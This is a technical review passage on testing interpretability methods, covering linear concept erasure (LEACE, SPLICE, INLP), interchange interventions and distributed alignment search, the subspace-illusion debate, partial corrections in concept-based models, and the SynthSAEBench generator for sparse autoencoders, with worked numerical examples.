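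Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence. Suppose two projections remove the same directions but write the remaining information along different ones. If a researcher retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights, and the best weights are unique, both projections lead to exactly the same predictions. An invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited vectors, so the classifier can adjust its weights to compensate. SPLICE should therefore score about the same as LEACE on the JSE test, where classifiers are retrained without this penalty.

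The choice still matters in two situations that the theorem doesn't cover. One is retraining with a penalty on large weights. In the two-feature example, the informative coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.6 after LEACE and 2.1 after SPLICE, so a classifier can use it with smaller weights after SPLICE, and the penalty does less harm. This may be why SPLICE beat LEACE in Holstege and colleagues' tests with penalized classifiers when the task and the concept were strongly correlated. They say they have no theory of when SPLICE should do better.

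The other situation is a network whose later layers stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, with LEACE and, separately, with SAL, a close relative of mean projection. Both methods block linear prediction of parts of speech, but the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

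Holstege and colleagues also tested SPLICE on fixed language models. They tried to remove stereotypes about professions, such as the assumption that a plumber is a man, while keeping factual information, such as that a waitress is a woman. For each model, they estimated the factor by which a one-point increase in the stereotype score or the factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

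| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits remove the effect of the stereotype, and SPLICE keeps the most factual information. But SPLICE also raises the original factor of 15.71 by more than half. The same happens in Llama 2 13B, while in Llama 3 8B the factor falls from 19.02 to 13.43. The stretching in the two-feature example could produce these increases. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

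### Erasing a concept that a classifier does not use

Some researchers erase a concept to find out whether a network uses it. In amnesic probing, they remove the concept with INLP, and if the network then gets worse at its task, they count that as evidence that it relied on the concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma checked this reasoning in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* by starting from a classifier that they knew did not use the concept. In their Synthetic-Text data, the main task is to detect whether a sentence contains a number word such as "one" or "fifteen". The unwanted concept is sentence length, which they control by padding. They represent each sentence as the sum of its pretrained word vectors.

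They trained the main classifier only on sentences with one value of the length label, so it could not learn to use length. They then froze it and ran INLP to remove length, using data sets that differed in how often the two labels agreed. Removing a concept that the classifier does not use should not affect its accuracy.

Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of agreement, and it fell sooner when agreement was higher. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on length.

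Stopping INLP when main-task accuracy begins to drop does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues changed the padding of sentences directly and measured how much this shifted the classifier's predicted probability. At 80% agreement, main-task accuracy began to drop at iteration 27, the seventh removal step. Changing the length at that point shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal, so the classifier depended more on length than the original did. The details differ at 90% and 60% agreement.

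LEACE would fail the same check on the JSE data. A frozen classifier that reads only *m* cannot be using *s*, so correctly removing *s* alone would leave its accuracy unchanged. At *r* = 0.8, however, LEACE lowers the classifier's calculated accuracy from 84% to 67% on correlated data and to 74% on uncorrelated data. The two-goal conflict makes such a drop unavoidable for any linear edit that blocks prediction, whichever directions it uses.

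Adversarial training, which Ravichander and colleagues also tried, has the same limit. When Kumar and colleagues used it on real sentence pairs, the accuracy of the classifier used to detect the concept fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed, rather than to 50%. A network that had completely lost the concept's own features could give the same result, because the main-task features still predict the concept that often. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the accuracy whether the removal worked. By a separate measure, the networks still relied on the concept.

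### Why INLP's first step can already do damage

Kumar and colleagues also prove that INLP can damage the main feature in its first step, but on the JSE data the first step is perfect. The two results rest on different assumptions about the labels and the probe.

The theorem assumes that the concept's own features separate its two classes perfectly. It also assumes a maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A logistic probe trained for long enough on separable data approaches the same solution. Finally, the theorem assumes that the main-task features also separate the concept's two classes among the examples nearest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept's features. Under these conditions, the probe always gives some weight to the main-task features, even though it could classify every example correctly without them.

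Suppose a dataset has four points, with the first coordinate representing the concept and the second the main task. The points (1, 1) and (2, −1) have the concept, and (−1, −1) and (−2, 1) do not. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) both classify every point correctly, but the nearest points are 1 from the first probe's boundary and 1.34 from the second's. The second is the maximum-margin probe, and its weights point 27 degrees away from the concept direction, (1, 0).

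INLP now subtracts each vector's component along (2, 1), which changes the second entry from *m* to 0.8*m* − 0.4*s*. A frozen classifier that uses only the second entry therefore begins to depend on the concept. For a vector such as (3, 1), the second entry changes from 1 to −0.4, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Later projections can't undo this mixing because they can only remove more of the representation, and by the theorem, enough of them can reduce it to zero.

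On the JSE data, by contrast, the classes overlap, so the logistic probe's weights depend on all the examples, not only on a few near the boundary. The generator computes the unwanted label from *s* alone, so with enough data such a probe gives *m* no weight. The damage comes in the second step, when *m* is the best remaining predictor of that label.

Noise in the features gives a third outcome. In the earlier example with correlated labels and noisy entries, a least-squares probe has weights (1, 0.33) no matter how many examples it is trained on, so INLP's first step is slightly wrong there too. Whether a benchmark detects damage in the first step depends on where its generator adds noise, so a test of INLP should include datasets with noise in different places.

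### What a nonlinear probe can still recover

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, and the JSE data are unsuited to testing whether nonlinear probes can still recover the unwanted label. In these data, *s* and *m* follow a joint normal distribution, for which zero correlation implies independence. After LEACE, the remaining coordinate *m* − *rs* is uncorrelated with *s* on the training distribution, so it is also independent of the unwanted label, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover that label from it.

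Features with only two values give a very different result. Let *a* and *b* each be −1 or 1 and agree in 90% of examples, which is again a correlation of 0.8. LEACE removes *a* and leaves *b* − 0.8*a*, which has four possible values:

| *a* | *b* | Share of examples | *b* − 0.8*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | 1.8 |

The average is zero for both values of *a*, as the guarantee requires, and a logistic probe learns a weight of zero. But each of the four values occurs with only one value of *a*, so a small neural network could recover *a* perfectly. If both original entries also have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best nonlinear probe is still right about 95% of the time.

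Without noise, the simple threshold rule "*a* is 1 if the number is positive" is right in 90% of examples. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about convex losses. Such losses heavily penalize the rare errors at −1.8 and 1.8, which are far on the wrong side of the threshold, while accuracy counts every error equally. A benchmark that tests erasure should therefore include both the training method and the accuracy of its probes.

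Researchers have tried to extend erasure to nonlinear probes with kernel methods, which apply a linear method to fixed nonlinear functions of the vectors. According to Belrose and colleagues, an edit fitted with one kernel does not protect well against probes that use another. They conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe and still preserve the rest of the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

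A synthetic benchmark is the exception, since its maker knows how the data are generated. In the example with two values, the maker could replace *a* with a new random value and redraw *b* independently of it, which would hide the concept from every probe. This would also destroy all the information about *b* in the representation. Keeping the original *b* would preserve the main feature, but a probe could then use it to predict *a* with 90% accuracy. Blocking prediction therefore still conflicts with removing only one feature, even when the edit is nonlinear.

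## Testing interventions that swap part of a representation

An interchange intervention changes a concept's value instead of erasing the concept, which tests a more detailed claim about what the network computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y*, stores the sum at some location, and then adds *z*. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the contents of that location into the same location during a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output of the second run changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

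In this example, a location is a group of whole neurons. When a variable is spread over many neurons, the researcher first has to find the directions that encode it.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions from the effects of the swaps themselves. If *W* is the invertible matrix it learns, the edited vector is

```
ĥ = W⁻¹ [ (I − D) W h_target + D W h_source ]
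```

*D* is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere, so it selects what to copy from the source. Training keeps the network's own weights fixed and adjusts only *W* to make the predicted output more probable after a swap. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

On the ten-class grid, take a target from class (1, 3) and a source from class (−1, 1):

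```
h_target = ( 1.05, 2.89,  0.31, ...)
h_source = (−0.93, 1.12, −1.50, ...)
```

If *W* is the identity matrix, swapping *g*₂ gives (1.05, 1.12, 0.31, …), and the classifier should answer (1, 1). The perfect edit described earlier would make the second entry 0.89 because it keeps the target's noise of −0.11, whereas the swap copies the source's noise of 0.12.

Suppose *W* has a small error, so that the coordinate for *g*₂ is the second entry plus 0.1 times the third. The swap then puts 1.12 + 0.1 × (−1.50 − 0.31) = 0.94 in the second entry, and the edited representation still belongs to class (1, 1). Over many pairs, the second entry has a standard deviation of 0.17 around its intended value instead of 0.10. With an ideal classifier, the calculated IIA is still 99.7%, so an IIA close to 100% does not rule out errors in *W*.

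In the original form of DAS, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses, *W* is a rotation, so a swap reads and writes along the same direction. This gives the wrong result when concepts overlap. In the earlier example with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the vector is (1.6, 0.8) when *a* = *b* = 1 and (−1.6, −0.8) when *a* = *b* = −1. Replacing the first vector's component along *u* with the second's gives (−1.6, 0.8), in which *a* is −2.2 instead of −1. If *W* can be any invertible matrix, the swap can read *a* with the weights (1, −0.75) and write it along (1, 0), which gives the correct vector, (−0.4, 0.8).

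### Swaps break the correlation in the noise

Even a perfect matrix breaks the within-class correlation, as noted earlier, because a swap combines noise values from two independent examples.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is, relative to the spread of the natural noise in each direction. If we scale both noise values to variance 1 and call their correlation *c*, the squared distance from the class centre is

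```
d² = (e₁² − 2c e₁e₂ + e₂²) / (1 − c²)
```

In natural vectors, the average of *e*₁*e*₂ is *c*, so the average of *d*² is (2 − 2*c*²) / (1 − *c*²) = 2. After a swap, the average of *e*₁*e*₂ is 0, and the average of *d*² rises to 2 / (1 − *c*²). The last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy of the best possible rule for classifying a single point as swapped or natural.

| Noise correlation *c* | Average *d*², natural | Average *d*², swapped | Best detection |
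|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.08 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10.5 | 76% |

The second row shows Grant and colleagues' generator, with its covariance setting treated as a correlation. The fault is almost invisible at that setting, so a benchmark meant to study it needs a much higher correlation.

Training cannot remove the fault, because only the plain swap of the second entry puts every class centre in the right place. A matrix could preserve the noise correlation by swapping the second entry minus *c* times the first. But the first entry also contains *g*₁, so this swap shifts the second entry by 2*c* whenever source and target differ in *g*₁. The shift is 0.4 at *c* = 0.2, which is most of the way to the boundary of the next class, and 1.8 at *c* = 0.9, which is nearly two whole classes.

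Grant and colleagues prove a related theorem about sets they call closed under coordinate swaps, meaning that exchanging any coordinates between any two points of the set gives another point of the set. The only such sets are products, which contain every combination of the values that occur on their separate axes. The proof builds any such combination one coordinate at a time, starting from a point in the set. Each step is a swap, so the result must also be in the set.

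If swapping coordinates between any two points in a convex set always gives another point in the set, the set must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A disc of radius *r* doesn't have this property, because swapping coordinates between (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) can give (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre.

Strictly, the theorem does not cover the grid data, because normally distributed noise can produce any point in the plane, and the whole plane is a product set. Swaps can still change how often each combination of entries occurs, unless the entries are independent. The ten class centres form a product set, but the centres of a group of eight classes do so only if the two missing classes share a value of *g*₂. Otherwise, some swaps produce a class that is not in the group.

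### Training on outputs or on vectors

To keep edited vectors close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues use what they call the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which they also tried on a language model. After each training swap, they find natural vectors that have the feature values the edited vector should have, and average them. In the example above, these are the vectors of class (1, 1), with an average of about (1, 1, 0, …, 0). The loss compares the edited vector *ĥ* with this average, *h*_CL:

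```
loss = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)
```

Comparing whole vectors would also penalize a correct swap for differences in the 16 noise entries, which it leaves unchanged. For the grid data, the comparison therefore uses only the parts of the two vectors that *W* assigns to each feature.

By default, each feature gets one coordinate. The two parts then lie on the same line, so their cosine is always 1 or −1. The cosine therefore has no gradient, and only the squared distance affects training. For a swap of *g*₂, the distance term for that feature averages 0.005 with the correct matrix and 0.5 with a matrix that swaps a noise entry instead.

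Like a probe, the CL loss needs only labelled vectors and doesn't use the classifier. This is harmless on the grid, where the classifier must use both features. But if the data contained a labelled feature that the network ignored, minimizing the CL loss would find it just as easily, and only the IIA would show that swapping it doesn't affect the network's output.

Training on the classifier's outputs gave a divergence of 0.032 along the feature dimensions and an IIA of 0.997. Training on the CL loss alone gave a divergence of 0.007 and an IIA of 0.9988. Both IIAs are close to 1 and hardly distinguish the methods, but the divergences differ by a factor of more than four.

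Part of that factor may come from how Grant and colleagues chose the matrices. They kept the matrix with the highest IIA from each training run on outputs, but the one with the lowest divergence from each run on the CL loss. Using the same rule for both would have been fairer. Because the true axes are known, they could also have used the identity matrix to measure how much divergence a perfect swap causes.

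### Transfer from sparse to dense classes

Grant and colleagues expected a matrix that causes less divergence to work better on new classes. In their harder test, they trained the matrix on widely spaced classes and tested it on closely spaced ones, and vice versa. Training with the CL loss gave a higher IIA on the new classes than training on outputs.

How much an error lowers the IIA depends on the spacing between classes. Suppose the sparse classes have *g*₂ = 0 or 4, the dense classes have *g*₂ = 2 or 3, and the coordinate for *g*₂ wrongly includes 0.5 times a noise entry. The swapped value then differs from the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.71. The sparse classes are 2 away from the boundary between them, so the IIA is still 99.7%, and training on outputs does little to correct the error. The dense classes are only 0.5 away from their boundary, and the IIA falls to 76%.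 The CL loss penalizes the error at any spacing, with a distance term for *g*₂ of 0.13, compared with 0.005 for the correct matrix.

They also ran a linear regression over 30 runs to predict IIA on the new classes from divergence during training. The slope was −0.34 with an R² of 0.73, so runs whose divergence was 0.1 higher had an IIA about 3.4 percentage points lower on average.

The reported p-value, below 0.001, assumes that the 30 runs are independent. The runs combine two groups of classes, five random seeds and three kinds of training (on outputs, on the CL loss, and on both). If runs with the same kind of training resemble each other, the regression largely compares the three kinds. The residuals are also far from normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 10.7 compared with 3 for a normal distribution, which suggests that a few runs did much worse than the line predicts.

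The slope also does not show that divergence causes poor transfer, because an error in the matrix, such as the unwanted 0.5 above, produces both. Keeping the correct matrix and raising the generator's noise correlation to 0.9 would separate the two effects, since divergence would increase while the IIA stayed close to 1.

### How much the coordinate axes help

The two features lie on coordinate axes, Grant and colleagues describe no rotation, and their matrix (*MM*ᵀ + 0.1*I*)*S* starts close to diagonal, so even an untrained matrix can often swap *g*₂ correctly. By a rough calculation, it does so in about 70% of pairs if each feature is assigned to the coordinate on its own axis and the entries of *S* start out equal in size. If a random rotation had first mixed the entries of all vectors, the figure would be about 20%, which is how often source and target have the same *g*₂ anyway.

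The form of the matrix also limits which features it can swap perfectly. A swap reads a coordinate with one row of *W* and writes it along one column of *W*⁻¹. On these data, a perfect swap requires both to lie along the feature's direction. The bracketed part of the matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so if *S* is the identity, the row and column are parallel only when both lie on the coordinate axis. The same holds for every allowed *S*. On rotated data, this kind of matrix could therefore not perform a perfect swap, because it would also have to read or disturb noise dimensions. A rotation matrix, as in the original DAS, does not have this limit.

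The experiment therefore shows that training can refine a nearly correct matrix, but it is much weaker evidence that training can find features in arbitrary directions.

### A unit that natural inputs never activate

An edit can also produce the right answer by the wrong route. The opening section mentioned a circuit by Grant and colleagues in which adding the difference between two class averages has this effect. It takes four numbers and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

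```
unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
score  = unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3
```

A positive score means class A. The two A vectors average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the two B vectors average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the edit adds their difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | Entries | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
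| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edited vectors count as class A. The first does so only through unit 3, which is silent for all four natural vectors.

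To confirm that divergence was responsible, Grant and colleagues project the edited vector onto the nearest mixture of the two A vectors. Unit 3 then becomes inactive, and the vector is no longer classified as A. But the nearest mixture is the average of the two A vectors, which scores 0 (last row). Every other mixture has a positive score, so the projection lands on the only mixture that cannot be classified as A. The second edited vector lands on the same point and also loses its classification, although it had relied on a unit that natural A vectors use.

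The check can also miss a problem. Changing the constant in unit 2 from −0.5 to −0.4 leaves all four natural classifications unchanged but raises the score of the average to 0.1. The projected vectors then pass as class A, even though unit 3 still supplies 0.5 of the first edited vector's score of 0.6. Recording which units an edit activates, which Grant and colleagues also recommend, reveals the problem with either constant.

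Activating a unit can have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the circuit has a third class, C, and a context value that adds to C's score. The edited vector switches from A to C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas the natural vectors, by calculation, switch only at 1.25 or above. Tests of the edit that used only context values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

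In another of their examples, the output is *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄. Natural vectors always have *h*₁ = *h*₂, so the first two entries cancel and the last two determine the output. It is 1 for (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying only *h*₂ from the second vector into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with an output of −1. The swap reproduces the second vector's output without changing the entries that normally determine it. They consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

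### The dispute over the subspace illusion

The three-entry network by Makelov and colleagues is an example of a general recipe that combines two directions. The recipe needs a *disconnected* direction, which differs between two inputs but cannot affect the output, and a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. Swapping along the sum of the two uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

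Real networks have many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units, whose activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues detect the illusion by removing the disconnected part of a learned direction and swapping along what remains. If the effect largely disappears, the direction was probably illusory. They compared a direction in a feed-forward layer with one in the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often the model then chose the other name. A reduction above 100% means the average preference reversed.

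| Swap | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its remainder | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its remainder | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction keeps about nine tenths of its effect and the feed-forward direction less than a third.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test rejects even directions that everyone accepts. In the three-entry network, which outputs twice the second entry plus the third, the accepted direction is the third axis. The remainder of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the remainder from input 5 into input 1 changes the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

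Their figure depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a line using a vector of length 1, and this remainder is shorter. Wu and colleagues add in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but rescaling makes the loss smaller. The rescaled swap turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, and the third axis passes the test.

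The illusory diagonal also passes the test. The network has a single output, so the remainder of any direction that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1), and a swap along that line always transfers the whole output. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and the accepted direction keeps 20%. Both versions of the test therefore fail to detect the illusion in the network built to demonstrate it. The test is less trivial in GPT-2, which has 768 outputs.

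Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. They read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 solves more than 90% of these sentences. They object to measuring the preference because it can halve without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that halves the preference matters even if it cannot reverse it alone. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not generalize to any other fact.

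Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole, at least approximately, and exactly in a linear network. In the three-entry network, swapping the whole state from 5 into 1 raises the output by 4. The third axis alone contributes +4, the diagonal (1, 1, 0) also contributes +4, and the other diagonal, (1, −1, 0), contributes −4. The illusory direction, (1, 1, 0), appears effective because swapping it alone leaves out the other diagonal, which would cancel its effect.

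Their result also predicts which direction DAS finds when its training rewards ever larger effects. In this network the most effective direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Swapping along it changes the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source's output is only 5. Training towards an output of exactly 5 would prevent this overshoot, but it would not single out the third axis, because swapping along the diagonal also gives 5.

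### Distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the network's output if it has no effect on the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues propose testing this by finding natural vectors near the edited one, separating out the part of the edit that lies outside their usual directions of variation, and adding this part to other natural vectors. If no output changes, the divergence counts as harmless.

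Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked this test on an extended version of the grid data, in which they planted units that are inactive on natural vectors. They set each method's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the interventions that relied on a planted unit. Measures of distance from the natural vectors also wrongly flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless divergences, while Grant and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4%.

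Liu and Chen's own method had no false alarms. It confines each later unit to the values that occur when unedited inputs lead to the same answer, then measures how much this weakens the decision. The method's design partly guarantees this result, because it switches off units that are naturally silent. Liu and Chen call such cases a sanity check.

They then planted similar pathways in language models and trained DAS on them. In GPT-2 Small, when the pathways drove individual units outside their natural range, 90% to 95% of DAS's successes in changing a pronoun's gender depended mainly on a planted pathway. For subject–verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, the share was at most 7%. These results support Makelov and colleagues' concern about what training can find but do not show how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

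### Correcting only some concepts

Replacing part of a representation can also help correct a concept-based model's predictions. This kind of model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses them to predict the species. If a concept is wrong, a user can replace it with the correct value. A list of concepts rarely contains all the information required for the task, so many of these models also use a *residual*, a set of unnamed numbers that the user leaves alone.

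Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, show that a correct replacement can make the prediction worse. In their proof, the known concept *C* and an unknown one *U* are each 0 or 1, and the model should output *C* + *bU*. The residual records only whether *U* differs from the *predicted* value of *C*. Suppose *b* = 3 and *C* = *U* = 1, so the right answer is 4. If the model wrongly predicts *C* = 0, the residual records a difference, so the model correctly infers *U* = 1 and outputs 3. If a user then corrects *C* to 1, the unchanged residual implies *U* = 0, and the output drops to 1. The squared error rises from 1 to 9, and it grows without limit as *b* increases.

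Correcting several concepts one at a time can make a model's output temporarily worse, even if correcting them all would improve it. Suppose a model adds its predicted values for two concepts. The true values are both 0, but it predicts 1 and −1. The errors cancel, so the sum is correct. Correcting only the first concept makes the sum −1.

For a larger test, Verghese and colleagues drew five known concepts and between 2 and 15 unknown ones from a normal distribution, and mixed them into 64 noisy inputs. Each example's label depended on a weighted sum of all the concepts. They compared three covariance conditions. In the first, all concepts were independent. In the second, a random correlation matrix linked all of them. In the third, concepts were correlated within the known and unknown groups, but the two groups were independent. With five known concepts, they could test all 32 sets of corrections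 and all 120 orders of making them. They trained 10,500 models.

Under ordinary training, 84% of the correction orders were harmful. Adding a loss that penalizes errors after the user has corrected every known concept made full correction beneficial on average, but partial corrections could still do harm. Adding a second loss to the first, which penalizes any single correction that increases the error, reduced the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%.

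The effects of these losses held in all three covariance conditions. In the grid data, by contrast, swaps do no damage when the noise is independent. A concept-based model estimates its concepts and its residual from the same noisy inputs, so their errors can be correlated even when the true concepts are not. Correcting one estimate then breaks the relationship between the errors. A benchmark for partial corrections must therefore control both the estimation errors and the correlations among the concepts.

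When the label gave more weight to concepts missing from the known list, full correction did more harm and more correction orders were harmful, but the worst harm from partial correction did not change. Verghese and colleagues found similar problems in models that use 50 known concepts to identify birds in photographs. When these models were trained with only the loss for full correction, 91.2% of the sampled correction orders passed through a state worse than no correction. Adding the loss for single corrections lowered this to 51.4%.

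## Testing sparse autoencoders on thousands of known features

The methods discussed so far start from a concept that the researcher has named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only the vectors and is meant to recover the directions that the network uses, which may number many thousands. A benchmark therefore needs thousands of known directions to check the result.

### Superposition

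A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other. A network can store more features than that by using directions that overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, their readings are 0.5 and the third is −1, so a threshold at zero still identifies the active features. If all three are active at that strength, they add up to the zero vector, which is the same result as when none are active.

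Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a high-dimensional space can hold thousands of features with little interference between any two.

### How an SAE is trained

An SAE tries to undo this storage. An encoder turns the representation *h* into a long list of coefficients *f*, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

```
f       = σ(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)
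rebuilt = W_dec f + b_dec

loss    = ‖h − rebuilt‖² + λ S(f) + α × (auxiliary term)
```

Each coefficient belongs to a *latent*, whose direction is a column of *W*_dec. A latent fires when its coefficient is above zero, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire per vector. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. *S* penalizes many or large coefficients, and the auxiliary term helps revive latents that have stopped firing.

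SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The standard L1 design penalizes the sum of the coefficients. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. TopK has no penalty and keeps the *k* largest coefficients of each vector, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so each vector keeps *k* on average. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct each vector from only the first 128 latents, only the first 512, and so on, which pushes general features into the early latents.

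The loss does not measure whether an SAE has learned the true features, and an SAE with wrong features can have a lower loss. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "poodle" has (0, 1), so a poodle is represented as (1, 1). The correct SAE uses two latents for a poodle, with coefficients that sum to 2. Another SAE could replace the poodle latent with one along (0.71, 0.71). It would reconstruct every vector just as well, but would use only one latent for a poodle, with a coefficient of 1.41. Its "dog" latent would then not fire for poodles, a failure called *feature absorption*.

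### Why two features are not enough

The ten-class grid would be a poor test of an SAE. Its two features fit at right angles in 18 dimensions, so there is no superposition. One feature is non-zero in every vector and the other in 80% of them, so sparsity does not help separate them. The 16 noise entries account for most of the variance, so the loss would mostly reward an SAE for reconstructing noise.

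Earlier synthetic tests of SAEs used only a few sparse, overlapping features. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, experiments that follow the 2022 toy models of superposition by Elhage and colleagues typically use fewer than ten features, which fire independently. Later studies added hierarchy or correlation, but each used its own small data generator, so their results could not be compared.

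### The generator of SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench* in February 2026 to replace these one-off tests. Its generator makes a vector in five steps:

```
g   ~ Normal(0, Σ)                     one number per feature
z_i = 1 if g_i > τ_i, otherwise 0      does feature i fire?
c_i = z_i × max(0, μ_i + σ_i ε_i)      how strongly? ε_i ~ Normal(0, 1)
c   = c after the hierarchy rules
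h   = c_1 d_1 + ... + c_N d_N + b
```

The standard model has *N* = 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The threshold τ_i determines how often feature *i* fires, which is its base rate. Base rates follow a power law, from 40% for the most common feature (τ_i = 0.25) to 0.05% for the rarest (τ_i = 3.29). On average, 34 features are active in each vector. Mean strength falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.

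The matrix Σ makes some features fire together. A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries, so the generator builds it from a much smaller matrix *F* with 25 columns:

```
Σ = F Fᵀ + diag(δ)        entries of F ~ 0.1 × Normal(0, 1)
```

The diagonal δ brings each feature's total variance to 1. The correlation between two entries of *g* is then typically about 0.05 in size, which is weak but matters for rare features. At +0.05, two features that each fire 1% of the time fire together about 1.4 times as often as they would by chance.

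Hierarchy creates a much stronger dependence between features. The model contains 128 trees, each with three levels below the root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. That makes 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features, and the rest belong to no tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time, just as a dog cannot be both a poodle and a husky. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.

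These rules suppress many firings, so the generator draws children more often to compensate. For example, suppose four children should each fire in 1% of vectors, under a parent that fires in 10%. The generator draws each child with probability 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 and discards it if the parent does not fire or a sibling is kept instead. Each child then fires in 1.07% of vectors, close to the target.

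Finally, the directions *d* overlap. They start as random vectors of length 1, and a short optimization pushes them slightly apart. For the average feature, the largest cosine with any other feature is about 0.15. The paper's appendix approximates this as √(ln *N* / *D*), where *D* is the number of dimensions, but that gives 0.11. A factor of 2 seems to be missing, since √(2 ln *N* / *D*) gives 0.16. Under either formula, overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features.

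*Superposition noise* is the error that this overlap causes in reading one feature. Suppose a researcher reads each feature by subtracting the constant part *b* from the vector and taking the dot product with the feature's true direction. The result is about 4.5 for an active feature and about 0 for an inactive one, but the other active features add a combined error with a standard deviation of roughly 0.95. A threshold halfway between the two values would misclassify fewer than 1% of the inactive features. Because there are over 16,000 inactive features, about 140 would be wrongly counted as active, in addition to the 34 that are.

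### Scores that need known features

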